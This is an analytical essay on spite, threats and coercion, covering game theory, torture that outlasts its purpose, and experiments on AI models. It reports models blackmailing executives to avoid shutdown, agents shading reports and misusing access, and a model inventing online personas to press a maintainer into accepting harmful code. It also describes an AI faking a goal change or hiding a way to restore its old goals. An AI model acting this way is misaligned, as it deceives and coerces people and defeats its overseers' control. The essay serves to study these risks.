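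In this example, a spiteful agent gains nothing if its opponent can't see the spite. The opponent still fights half the time, so the spiteful agent averages 1.5, the same as each agent in an ordinary pair. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a more general result by Dekel and colleagues. In their models, evolution does not select for caring about other agents' outcomes when nobody can observe agents' preferences.

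### Changing one's own goals to make threats believable

An AI system might also adopt such a preference deliberately. An agent normally has good reason to protect its goals, because an AI that wants only paperclips, for example, would expect fewer of them if it came to want something else. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that this reason can cease to apply when other agents respond to what the AI wants. They build on AI researcher Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might add to its goals a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and reveal it to deter attacks.

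Miller and colleagues set three conditions for an AI to have a reason to change its goals. It must expect the change to advance its old goals, it must care how others will treat it, and they must be able to observe at least part of the change. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would fail the second condition, so greater capability could remove this motive unless the AI had rivals of similar power.

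The requirement that others observe the change is hard to meet. An AI would do even better by convincing others that it had changed when it hadn't, and they would know this. It might also change its goals sincerely but hide a mechanism that later restored the old ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could show one another their code, or let an agreed program inspect it and report only the AIs' goals. But an AI that can rewrite its goals once can probably do so again, so others have reason to discount what they find.

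Even a preference that everyone can see may do an agent more harm than good. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents have given themselves this preference, neither gets anything. A potential victim could likewise make itself hate giving in to threats. If the threatener had already committed itself to punishing refusals, it would then have to spend resources on a punishment that changed nothing.

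The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that other agents would respond much to how spiteful an AI is, because they may not know how spiteful it is or may have made commitments of their own. It gives this as a reason not to worry that a less spiteful AI would be easy to exploit. The same doubt weakens the case for spite as a commitment device, which works only if others respond to it.

An agent choosing a new preference for itself would probably do better with one narrower than spite. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking its word. Others would then believe both its threats and its promises to stop, whereas a spiteful agent cannot convincingly promise to stop. The AI would still hurt those who refused its demands, but it would have no reason to hurt anyone else.

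Training is less precise than deliberate choice. A system may learn a simple desire to punish more easily than a calculation of when punishment is useful. Training can also fail to correct excessive punishment. If agents in training always cooperate because each expects endless retaliation for a single betrayal, the retaliation never happens, so training never penalises its harshness.

### Spite that nobody uses as a signal

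The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three other ways in which training could produce spite, none of which depends on influencing an opponent's beliefs.

Spite can directly benefit an agent if training rewards it for beating other agents. When only the top scorer survives, lowering a rival's score is as good for the agent as raising its own. Developers already use competitive training of this general kind. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by having them play zero-sum games against copies of themselves, and *GameSmith* (2026) extends such self-play to synthesised games. Both are meant to improve reasoning, and an improvement in reasoning is not evidence that a model has become spiteful.

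El and Zou show in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) that competition can at least reward other kinds of harm. They optimised models to win over simulated audiences, and in their social media test, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. But they measured dishonesty, and an agent can lie to win customers without aiming to make anyone worse off.

An AI could also learn spite from people. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but that a desire to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found general ill will to be more common, with a third of people in its choice experiments putting negative weight on the other person's payoff, though for many of them the ill will could be slight. Models may not learn all of this ill will, since *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport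 virtue* (2026) found less malice in models than in people.

Finally, a useful disposition may generalise badly. Revenge probably evolved in humans because it deters attacks, yet people take revenge on strangers they will never meet again, and they match the punishment to the offence more than to its likely effect on future behaviour. Something similar could happen in language models, where training on one narrow behaviour sometimes brings out a collection of related traits. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* now focuses on how such collections, or personas, come to include spitefulness and sadism. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) explains why to study them.

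### Experiments with language models

A good test of spite must rule out other reasons for harming a rival. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to choose how many points they and a rival model would receive. In one version, the choices were 5 for itself and 7 for the rival, 4 and 2, 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. Taking 5 is best for maximizing the model's own points, and taking 4 is best for finishing ahead. Taking 1 instead of 4 leaves the model's lead unchanged, so the only effect of giving up those 3 points is that the rival loses 3 as well.

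In one transcript, Qwen-3-30B switched from the 5-point option to the 1-point option after an aggressive move by its opponent, although the 4-point option would have given it the same lead. Llama-4-Maverick repeatedly accepted losses to reduce its rival's score, while Mistral-Small-3.2 stayed cooperative throughout. But the prompts described the task as an evaluation and included whether each model was ahead or behind. A model may have treated beating its rival as the task, which would make the harm instrumental.

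Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, removed most of the practical reasons for punishment. An observer with 10 points watched someone divide 30 points with another player, and could give up as many as 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The game was anonymous and was played only once, so punishing could neither deter the divider nor build a reputation. All four models punished more often than people did, and were less influenced by how many points they had to give up. They punished much more at a 16–14 split than at 15–15. This resembles a terminal preference for punishing unfairness, though the models may have been reproducing what people write about it. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and the two reasoning models among them behaved more like people.

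A more direct test for signalling is to remove the audience. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) simulated people with language models and found that 64.8 per cent punished a selfish act when others could see them, against 48.9 per cent in private. Some of the punishment was therefore meant to be seen, but most did not need an audience. Punishing signalled trustworthiness, since other agents placed more trust in those who had punished.

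Another test is whether retaliation stops when it can no longer affect the future. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a model controlled a firm's output in a market with one rival. When the rival broke their tacit agreement and sharply increased production, the model raised its own output from 3.75 to 5. After the rival cut production as an apology, the model went back to 3.75, which a spiteful agent would have had little reason to do. In the final round, it chose the most profitable output.

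The final-round test works only if a model accounts for when the game will end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models did not change their behaviour in the last round even when the instructions identified it. If such a model punished someone in the last round, its choice might not have reflected the fact that there were no later rounds to influence. Small changes in presentation can also affect behaviour. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

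In one simulation, an aggressor clearly lost more than it gained by attacking. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes an agent instructed to pursue its own survival and reproduction. It decided that another agent of the same selfish type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly. A cooperative group killed the weakened victim and then the attacker, which by then had no potential allies left.

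Models may also do harm for reasons unrelated to spite or reputation. *The Pain Axis* (2026) offered models buttons that would relieve their "pain" but cause harm, such as deleting a user's files. Under normal conditions, the two larger models chose a harmful button first in no more than 4 per cent of trials. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity along a direction associated with pain, one model chose to delete the files in 30 per cent of trials and the other in 56 per cent. This harm was a by-product, because a button that brought relief without deleting anything would have worked just as well.

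## Testing for institutional drift: abuse that continues without serving its purpose

A government may begin torturing people to get information, frighten them or look strong, and still be doing it years after it no longer serves any of these purposes. This is institutional drift, and it starts with delegation.

### What the leader cannot see

In *What Stops the Torture?* (2010), the political scientists Courtenay Conrad and Will Moore treat the chain of command from leader to interrogator as a principal-agent problem. The leader, as principal, delegates the questioning of prisoners to the interrogator, as agent. The interrogator knows what he did to a prisoner, while the leader sees only the interrogator's report. An interrogator who believes that force sometimes works and expects not to be caught may torture without orders.

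In its simplest form, he uses force whenever

p·b > q·F

Here p is his estimate of the chance that force will bring a confession, b is what a confession is worth to him, q is the chance that someone catches him, and F is the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.3, b is 10, q is 0.02 and F is 50. He expects to gain 3 and lose 1, so he uses force. The leader could stop him by raising q above 0.06.

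Suppose that each such interrogation loses the government 5 in public cooperation, and that the inspections needed to prevent it would cost 2. The government as a whole would be better off with the inspections. But a leader who bears only a fifth of the loss and has to find the money for inspectors loses 1 by doing nothing and 2 by acting. The interrogator and the leader have both acted sensibly in their own interests, and the government is 5 worse off each time. Neither of them has considered what the government hoped to learn from its prisoners, so the torture can continue after the government has stopped expecting to learn anything.

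### How rarely governments stop

Conrad and Moore report that about 78 per cent of governments tortured in a given year between 1981 and 1999, and that 93 per cent of those continued the next year. If every torturing government had the same 7 per cent chance of stopping each year, an average spell of torture would last about 14 years, and nearly half of these governments would torture every year for the next decade. Stopping would often be temporary, too, since about a quarter of non-torturing governments would have to start or resume each year for the overall share to stay near 78 per cent.

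Persistence alone is weak evidence of drift, because a government that faces a rebellion every year may have the same reason to torture every year. Whether the torture stops when the rebellion does is more telling. Conrad and Moore found only seven spells of torture that ended while the government faced violent dissent. After the dissent had ended, 12 of 95 spells ended. A threat seems to keep torture going, but in most cases the torture outlasted the threat. Some of those governments may have feared that the rebels would return.

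Once violent dissent was over, governments with popular elections and a free press were more likely to stop the abuse. Voters and journalists can make it politically damaging for a leader to ignore it. Governments with more veto points, meaning people or bodies that must agree to a change of policy, were less likely to stop. Veto points can block reforms that would restrain the police, even though we usually think of them as protecting citizens from the executive.

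The legal system affects the interrogator's side of the calculation. In his Carnegie Council talk *Torture and Democracy* (2008), Rejali reports that torture is closely associated with laws that let the police hold people for a long time before they see a judge, and with courts that value confessions highly. His example is Japan, where the police could hold a suspect for 24 days, release him and arrest him again on the same charge. He says 86 per cent of crimes there ended in a full confession, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in the United States, England and France. Long detention lowers q, and a court that relies on confessions raises b.

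The sizes of the effects Conrad and Moore report are much less certain than their directions. They had only twelve endings from which to separate the influence of elections, newspapers and veto points, and the confidence intervals are very wide. The article also describes a risk ratio of 51 as "50% greater", when it means 51 times as likely.

### Counting what governments hide

Country ratings of torture are based on allegations, which are more numerous where officials record and publish complaints. Amnesty International and the US State Department have repeatedly reported allegations of ill-treatment and torture by Swedish security forces. *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden* (2018) attributes this surprising record to the Swedish bureaucracy's extreme openness about such complaints. A rating that takes allegations at face value will therefore overstate torture in Sweden relative to a police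 state where victims have nobody to tell.

Incomplete or delayed reporting can distort the persistence figures in both directions. If monitors miss a year of torture, a spell appears to end when it has not, which could explain some of Conrad and Moore's 12 endings. But a government that stops torturing may also become more open at the same time, so that old complaints surface and the spell appears to continue.

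Conrad and colleagues used a newer collection that separates Amnesty's allegations by agency for 1995 to 2005. The military faced some allegation of torture in nearly 30 per cent of its country-years (one country in one year), and civilian intelligence services in fewer than 3 per cent. Of the country-years with a usable rating for the military, 8.5 per cent were rated "systemic", the highest level. These figures are lower than Conrad and Moore's 78 per cent partly because each covers a single agency, and because the collection leaves out allegations limited to one place or a short period.

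The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT, 2025) has since launched a Global Torture Index with about 90 local groups and experts, many of whom work directly with survivors. Their local knowledge should make the index less dependent on what governments choose to publish. But it began with only 26 countries, so it cannot yet replace the older ratings for worldwide comparisons.

### When torture replaces other work

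Mialon and colleagues also work out when permission to torture makes an agency put less effort into everything else. Let s be the chance that ordinary police work stops an attack, and h the chance that the agency has strong evidence against a guilty captive if the attack is still under way. Both rise with effort, by s′ and h′ for a little more work. A total ban on torture makes the agency work harder than a rule allowing torture on strong evidence if

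h·s′ > h′·(1 − s)

The left side measures how far torture substitutes for the work, and the right side measures how useful the work is for getting permission to torture.

Suppose an attack is under way, its success would be a loss of 100 to the agency, and the agency holds one of the attackers. (These numbers are invented.) The agency stops 40 per cent of such attacks with little ordinary work and 60 per cent with hard work, but the extra effort counts as a loss of 18. Strong evidence turns up 60 per cent of the time with little work and 70 per cent with hard work, and torture succeeds half the time.

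| Rule | Agency's loss with little work | Agency's loss with hard work | What it chooses | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture banned | 60 | 58 | Hard work | 40% |
| Torture allowed on strong evidence | 42 | 44 | Little work | 42% |

Allowing torture makes the public slightly less safe, even though torture works half the time. But it lowers the agency's expected loss from 58 to 42, because the agency saves so much effort. Its officers would sincerely say that torture helps them do their job. They might torture despite a ban if the penalty were small.

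This can lead to a slippery slope, in which allowing torture in a few cases increases its use in others. Mialon and colleagues show that this can happen even if the legal standard never changes, whereas critics of legal torture usually worry that judges will gradually relax the standard of evidence or that the public will get used to the practice. In the example, torturing a guilty captive saves the agency 50 on average. If the penalty for illegal torture is 10, the agency will risk it whenever it thinks the captive is more than 20 per cent likely to be guilty. After careful work, a captive with little evidence against him might be only 10 per cent likely to be guilty, so the agency leaves him alone. After careless work, the lack of evidence is a weaker sign of innocence, so he might be 25 per cent likely to be guilty, and the agency tortures him too.

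The same model can also produce the opposite result. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz has argued that torture happens anyway and that requiring a judge's warrant would reduce it. He could be right if strong evidence is hard to get and the agency must investigate more carefully to obtain a warrant, because the extra work would also clear more innocent people. The slide is more likely if strong evidence is common and depends little on effort. Careless work can also produce convincing evidence against an innocent person, whom the agency could then torture under a warrant without penalty.

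Their argument is deductive and has no data behind it, but they cite cases that Rejali collected. In Algeria, French soldiers tortured a suspect without first checking his belongings, which gave the resistance time to move a bomb factory. Radicals in the Algerian resistance made a policy of naming moderates under torture, and the army wiped out the moderate opposition because it did not check the names. In 1995, police in the Philippines arrested a man with bomb-making materials and tortured him instead of trying to decrypt his computer. He revealed little that was specific, but the computer turned out to contain detailed plans for blowing up airliners.

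Loss of skill may be a cause of torture as well as a result. Rejali says that the Gestapo turned to torture after losing many experienced officers in the war, and that their young replacements never learned basic policing. After Czech resistance fighters killed the Nazi governor Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, Hitler demanded results by any means, and the Gestapo arrested, tortured and killed more than 7,500 people. A career policeman at its Prague headquarters thought this was stupid and offered a reward instead. The reward brought in over a thousand tips, and a member of the resistance walked in and betrayed the operation. If an agency has no officers like him left, its p_a (the chance of succeeding without torture) is low, and torture may look like its best option. An assessor would have to ask how the agency lost the ability to succeed without it.

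### Breaking a rule because it is a rule

Torture often returns after a government forbids it. *The Persistence of Torture* (d'Ambruoso, 2016) argues that two features of the ban help explain this. First, the ban is vague. Nobody can specify the hour at which a hardship becomes torture, so officials can compare themselves favourably with the enemy, find a milder name for what they do, or redefine torture to exclude it. Second, a ban can make torture look effective. People who think that international politics rewards cheats may conclude that a method must work if decent countries refuse to use it. The same official can believe that a practice is harsh enough to work but mild enough to be legal.

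A belief of this kind can persist through many failures because it did not come from counting successes. It keeps the interrogator's p high regardless of what the interrogations produce.

d'Ambruoso looks for this pattern in the American war in the Philippines from 1899 to 1902, in the CIA from its foundation to the Vietnam War, and in the fight against terrorism after 2001. In the Philippines, officers and soldiers defended themselves by saying how much worse the enemy was. In the 1950s, the CIA tried to copy and improve on what it took to be communist methods of controlling minds. President Eisenhower believed that the country had to bend some rules in secret against an unscrupulous enemy. The CIA's interrogation manual of 1963 contrasted its own preferred methods with cruder physical ones.

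Some of the worst American conduct in the Philippines took place from mid-1901 to 1902, when the war was nearly over. This timing fits drift better than desperation, but electoral politics may also explain the delay. Officers and politicians had been telling voters that the war was going well, so they waited until after the 1900 election to adopt harsher tactics in general.

The evidence for d'Ambruoso's account is uneven, as he acknowledges. He finds gaps between what leaders in Washington believed and what soldiers did in the Philippines. In Vietnam, much of the torture came from anger, revenge and racism, and soldiers who testified afterwards called it torture without making excuses. All three of his cases come from one country and torture occurred in each, so they cannot show how often officials faced the same vague rule and held the same belief in cheating but did not torture.

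### Methods that leave no marks

Monitoring ought to reduce torture by raising q. Rejali argues that it has also changed how people torture. People are less likely to believe a prisoner who shows no injuries, so an interrogator who thinks journalists or doctors may examine his prisoners has a reason to choose methods that leave no marks. These methods lower q again without reducing the pain.

Rejali spent more than a decade tracing the origins of modern torture methods, largely by sorting survivors' accounts by year and place. He found that methods which leave few marks became common first in democracies, where reporters and human rights groups were watching. They spread to authoritarian states as international monitoring grew from the 1960s, because those governments did not want a bad record to endanger their foreign aid. About nine countries used one such method before 1960, and the number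 then doubled every decade. When monitoring collapsed in the former communist bloc, torturers there went back to methods that leave scars.

It is hard to prove that monitoring caused the change, because torturers also copy one another. The reversal in the communist bloc supports Rejali, since copying alone would not explain why torturers gave up the newer methods when nobody was watching. If he is right, a fall in the number of injured prisoners is poor evidence that torture has declined, and the ratings may miss more torture in well-monitored countries than in others. Rejali makes clear in *Why have modern democracies been such important innovators of torture?* that authoritarian states nevertheless have the worse record.

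Deterrence depends on publicity, so it is an unlikely explanation for torture when interrogators take care to leave no trace and nobody outside the building knows about it. The interrogators may still want information or confessions, or they may be continuing out of habit.

Habits of abuse can outlast their original purpose. American soldiers who had served in the Philippines took jobs as policemen when they came home, and according to Rejali a method from that war then appeared across the American South and in military lockups between 1902 and 1920. The men no longer faced Filipino rebels, but they had kept the skill and found a new use for it. Rejali estimates that torture in a war continues to have effects at home for about 20 years.

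In Rejali's survey, only about a third of torture cases in democracies were related to a national emergency. In many of the others, homeowners and businessmen wanted clean streets and did not ask how the police achieved them. Between 1972 and 1994, Chicago police commander Jon Burge and 50 or 60 detectives under him coerced confessions from suspects. So many death sentences in Illinois rested on confessions connected with these detectives that nobody could tell which prisoners were guilty, and the governor suspended executions. Chicago agreed to pay $20 million to the first few men released from death row.

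### Attacks from abroad

Torture can also increase because leaders loosen their control in a crisis. Conrad and colleagues studied terrorist attacks and torture in 135 countries from 1995 to 2005, using the data that distinguish between agencies. They expected armies to respond more than police forces to transnational terrorism, in which the attackers, victims or targets are foreign. Armies prepare mainly for war against other states and often know little about a foreign terrorist group. Torture is a quick way to try to get the missing information, and soldiers in many countries know the methods because they are trained to resist them. Civilian leaders also tend to allow the army more secrecy and freedom when the threat comes from abroad.

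In their model, the probability of systemic military torture the following year rises from 2.8 per cent with no transnational attacks to 23.6 per cent with twenty. The 95 per cent interval around the second figure runs from 8.0 to 45.7 per cent, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Three transnational attacks raise the probability by 1.3 percentage points, and ten raise it by about 6.5. Twenty domestic attacks raise it by less than one point. Police torture had no significant link with either kind of terrorism, though it did increase with domestic dissent.

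The effect of transnational attacks appeared only in more democratic countries and was strongest in the most democratic ones. Conrad and colleagues suggest that voters object less when the victims are foreigners, and that democratic armies concentrate on foreign enemies while armies elsewhere are often busy with coups and civil wars. Elections and a free press therefore seem to help end torture after a domestic conflict, but don't seem to prevent soldiers from starting it after an attack from abroad.

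Other explanations are possible. Torture may provoke terrorism, as Conrad and colleagues acknowledge. They reduce this problem by comparing attacks in one year with torture in the next, but torture and terrorism can both persist for years. Democracies may also produce more allegations after an attack because their journalists investigate more, as the Swedish case suggests.

These armies may well have an information motive, at least at first, so the increase counts as drift only if nobody restores the old controls afterwards. Rejali writes that an organisation with permission to torture tends to find more kinds of victim, add methods that nobody approved, and become less responsive to the people in charge. He was not surprised when the CIA destroyed its interrogation videotapes without legal permission, since an organisation that tortures starts to worry about protecting itself. These changes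 come faster in wartime, because units operate far from headquarters and cannot easily tell civilians from fighters.

### The Stanford Prison Experiment

Many accounts of how ordinary people come to abuse prisoners rely on the Stanford Prison Experiment. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had student volunteers play guards and prisoners in a mock prison. Some of the guards became cruel, and he ended the experiment after six days. Zimbardo concluded that the situation was responsible, and that many normal people will abuse their power over others if they are made guards. If that were true, almost any prison would drift into abuse by itself.

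Few specialists would now rely much on that conclusion. Scholars have listened to tapes from the Stanford archive, and Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* reports that being given the role of guard did not by itself make people cruel, and that the experimenters used psychological tactics to get the behaviour they wanted. In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes an 18-minute recording of a meeting between the prison's "warden", who was working with Zimbardo, and a guard who was reluctant to behave that way. According to PsyPost, only a third of the guards abused prisoners, which the psychologist Erich Fromm saw as evidence against Zimbardo's interpretation.

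The French researcher Thibault Le Texier also challenged the story of how the experiment ended. According to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, he found that three prisoners, not five, left because of emotional distress, and that at least one of them had faked it. By the sixth day the guards were losing control of the remaining prisoners, and a lawyer's visit had raised doubts about whether the experimenters could legally hold them.

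The guards' cruelty was real, but the tapes are better evidence of a principal who wanted harshness and got it from some of his agents than of abuse that nobody encouraged. An assessor who finds cruel guards should therefore look for pressure from above before blaming drift. Ordinary people can still become torturers. Rejali notes that organisations that torture choose people for their loyalty and avoid recruiting sadists, who do not follow rules. His evidence comes from interviews with real torturers, so it does not depend on the Stanford experiment.

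### Telling drift from policy

An assessor can rarely read a leader's mind, but policy and drift should leave different traces.

| What to look at | More likely policy | More likely drift |
|---|---|---|
| The threat ends | Torture soon declines | It continues, often against new kinds of victim |
| Reports show that it is failing | Leaders change the method or stop | Nobody asks for such reports, or they make no difference |
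| Choice of victims | People who may know something, or whose suffering others will notice | Whoever is already in custody |
| Records | Whether answers proved true, or whether opponents became quieter | Numbers of arrests and confessions |
| Who is kept in the dark | Outsiders | The torturers' own superiors |
| Units facing the same threat | Similar levels of torture | Levels that depend on the local commander |

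The last row is especially useful because it does not require waiting for a threat to end. If two police districts have similar crime and the same orders, but suspects in only one complain of torture, the orders are unlikely to be the reason. The assessor has to check that suspects in the other district are equally able to complain.

A leader who wants torture but also wants to deny it can imitate most of the signs in the right-hand column. He can give vague orders, ask for no reports and let subordinates take the blame. Rejali describes police in democracies who tortured sometimes on their own initiative, sometimes in collusion with local citizens, and sometimes with their government's quiet approval. These cases may look alike from outside. Promotions can help to tell them apart, since promoting an officer after learning what he has done is a deliberate choice. A leader's response to a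 cheap remedy can also help. A minister who refuses to let a doctor examine prisoners, when the examination would cost almost nothing, probably does not want to know the result.

Whether abuse serves its purpose may also differ between levels of the same institution. The Chicago detectives had an instrumental reason to hurt suspects because confessions closed their cases. Some residents got the order they wanted and did not ask about the method. The city as a whole got convictions it could not trust and had to pay damages, and for 22 years its officials did not stop the detectives.

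## What changes when the agent is an AI

An AI system would not share the Chicago detectives' interest in closing cases, and it might have no revulsion to overcome. Inflicting suffering may therefore be useful to it under different conditions than it was to human torturers. Nobody has seen an AI system run a prison or put down a rebellion, so any conclusion about AI drawn from the human cases is an inference, and experiments with current models can test only parts of it.

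### What it costs to hurt someone

The interrogator's cost, c, covered her time, her revulsion and the risk of prosecution. An AI would almost certainly need less time, because it can run many instances of itself in parallel (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*).

Revulsion is harder to predict. Software has none by nature, but developers can train a model to refuse, and a model that always refuses behaves as if c were very large. Current models differ greatly in how readily they refuse, so it is a poor assumption that any particular system has no conscience.

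A court can punish the people who run a model but cannot imprison the model itself. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. The prospect of retraining deters a model only if it aims to avoid retraining, and that aim also gives it a reason to hide what it did.

In many of the human cases, the largest loss came from how everyone else reacted, and automation does little to reduce it. Torture turned Algerians against France, and they would probably have been just as angry if machines had done it.

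Even so, a large fall in c would matter much more than a small one. In the example of the suspect with 100 units of information, halving c barely helped an interrogator who cannot commit herself. Cutting it to a fifth raises the ceiling on what she can gain from 0.25 to about 22, compared with 45 for an interrogator who can commit herself. When c is close to zero, a threat stays believable even if the suspect probably knows nothing.

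### Commitment and speed

The speed of software has the opposite effect. An AI agent works in short steps and can change course at each one. If it reconsiders ten times as often as the interrogator in the example, each threat covers only a tenth of the pain, and the ceiling falls from 22 to about 2. An AI that weighed every decision afresh would be bad at making long threats for the same reason a thoughtful human interrogator is, and it could have far more chances to change its mind.

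A program can also follow a fixed rule without reconsidering it. If other people could inspect the rule, they might believe both the threat and the promise to stop, as Miller and colleagues suggested for AIs that show one another their code. But whoever runs the program can usually change the rule, and the system itself might do so. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) argues that an AI with enough self-awareness could reflect on its goals and change them, though Ward knows of no test that measures this ability. Someone already under threat would find it hard to trust that neither the operator nor the system would rewrite the rule.

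### Checking answers and finding them elsewhere

The Spanish Inquisition spent months gathering testimony to check confessions against. An AI with access to messages, payments and location records might gather such evidence in minutes. This would make coerced answers more valuable, because the agent would act on false ones less often. But the records would often contain the answer themselves, and then the agent would not need to question anyone.

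Most of the other alternatives to coercion improve as well. A system that talks to thousands of people at once can persuade some and deceive others. It can also pay informants in small instalments, which worked in Baliga and Ely's model. Digital surveillance already gives governments much of the information their predecessors tried to get by interrogating prisoners.

The example of the garrison looking for an arms store shows how these changes interact. The first row of the table has the original figures, and the stakes are still 100. The new figures are also invented, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

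| Change | p_s | c_s | p_a | c_a | Suffering yields | Alternative yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 25 | 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Software does the labour | 0.3 | 20 | 0.4 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| The agent can commit itself | 0.6 | 20 | 0.4 | 5 | 40 | 35 |
| The agent infers more from data | 0.6 | 20 | 0.7 | 5 | 40 | 65 |

Cheap labour doesn't affect the choice between torture and other ways of getting information, because it helps both equally. The ability to make binding commitments makes torture the better choice, but better inference reverses this. The danger therefore arises when an agent can bind itself but can't get the information another way, for instance because it exists only in one person's memory.

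Better inference weakens an agent's motive to inflict suffering for information more than its motive to inflict it for deterrence. Knowing where a dissident lives does not make the dissident obey, though it makes threats easier to target. A well-informed agent could also do without threats and lock the dissident out of a bank account or a building.

### Staff who refuse or talk

The torture complexes that Rejali described need a large staff, and each member can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Suppose that a programme needs 100 people and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 87 per cent. If copies of a single model do all the work, and there is a 2 per cent chance that this model is the kind that would report it, the chance of exposure from inside is 2 per cent. (Real colleagues influence one another, so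 the human figure is too high, but the difference would still be large.)

The same fact can work against the programme, because a model that refuses will tend to refuse in every copy, and an operator cannot replace one copy with a more willing one. An operator also cannot assume that a model will keep a secret. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes case studies of models that coached whistleblowers.

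An institution with fewer people also has fewer grudges, habits and careers, which were the usual sources of institutional drift. Experiments are needed to find out whether software has its own versions of these.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported experiments in which models from across the AI industry blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced or switched off. In the best-known scenario, a model working inside a company learns that it is going to be shut down and that an executive is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose.

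The threat is plainly a means to an end, but it need not involve suffering. An executive who felt no distress and simply wanted to keep his job would have the same reason to give in, and if he did, the model would achieve its goal without exposing anyone. The experiment therefore shows a model using the threat of a loss as leverage, which is much more ordinary than choosing to cause someone pain because the pain will achieve a goal.

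An obvious objection is that the researchers built a situation in which blackmail was the natural next move. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived" and criticises their immediate time pressure. A model might treat such a scenario as a story and write the ending that seems to fit.

It is also doubtful whether the models acted for the reasons they gave. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took, from each of four models, 20 written chains of reasoning that had ended in blackmail. They removed one sentence at a time and let the model continue from that point, 100 times for each sentence. Statements about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest kind to get rid of, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan mattered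 more. They conclude that the decision seems to come from noticing leverage and planning to use it, and that the talk of survival is more like a justification added afterwards.

That does not rule out an unstated wish to survive. In another experiment in the same paper, a model given a hint about an exam answer never mentioned the hint, yet its reasoning leaned a little further towards the hinted answer as it went on. A wish to survive could influence every step in the same way without appearing in any sentence that a researcher could delete.

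The experiments support the idea that reconsidering can lead an agent to abandon a threat. When Macar and colleagues resampled a model's reasoning until it expressed a doubt or an ethical concern in its own words, blackmail fell, in some cases to zero. Sentences written by the researchers had little effect.

### More ordinary offices

AM-BENCH tries to address the complaint about artificial situations. Zhang and colleagues wrote 35 scenarios, set in seven industries, in which an agent doing routine work comes across both a threat to its existence, goals, tools or resources and an opportunity to misbehave. They ran ten models 25 times on each scenario, and another model judged the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1 per cent.

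Most of that misbehaviour has nothing to do with coercion. The typical opening is a chance to shade a report, game an evaluation or use somebody else's access. Three scenarios come closer:

- An insurance agent is reviewing the expense claims of an adjuster who wants to shut it down, and could hold up her money with baseless fraud flags.
- An advertising agent finds private appointments, made on company time, in the calendar of the executive who ordered its shutdown.
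- An office agent facing a downgrade finds questionable expenses in the file of the manager responsible for technology.

Both Gemini models that Zhang and colleagues tested had high rates throughout the finance scenarios, which include the expense claims, while GPT-5.5 and both Claude models were at or near zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a high rate in the scenario with the manager's expenses, but that figure includes runs in which the agent obstructed the downgrade by means other than blackmail.

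An agent with an instrumental reason to misbehave should do so less when it has less to gain. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the threat but leaving the opportunity to misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misbehaviour fell from 62.1 to 34.5 per cent, as expected, but GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 14.3 to 18.1 per cent. Part of this behaviour may not be a response to any threat, although some opportunities, such as access to a better tool, would be useful even to an agent under no threat. With neither a threat nor an opportunity, no model's rate exceeded 1.3 per cent.

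Many of the misbehaving agents also showed little sign of having weighed the decision. In 44.9 per cent of its runs, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved without either recognising some part of the situation, acknowledging that the action was wrong, or explaining its choice. It misbehaved while doing all three in only 9.7 per cent. Models do not always write down what influences them, so this is weak evidence about what the model took into account, but it is a reason not to assume that every bad act is calculated.

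### Pressure on a real person

A model has also pressured someone outside a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a difficult cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project. It invented several people online and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student in Texas had warned the maintainer, and the agent used another invented person to try to discredit the student.

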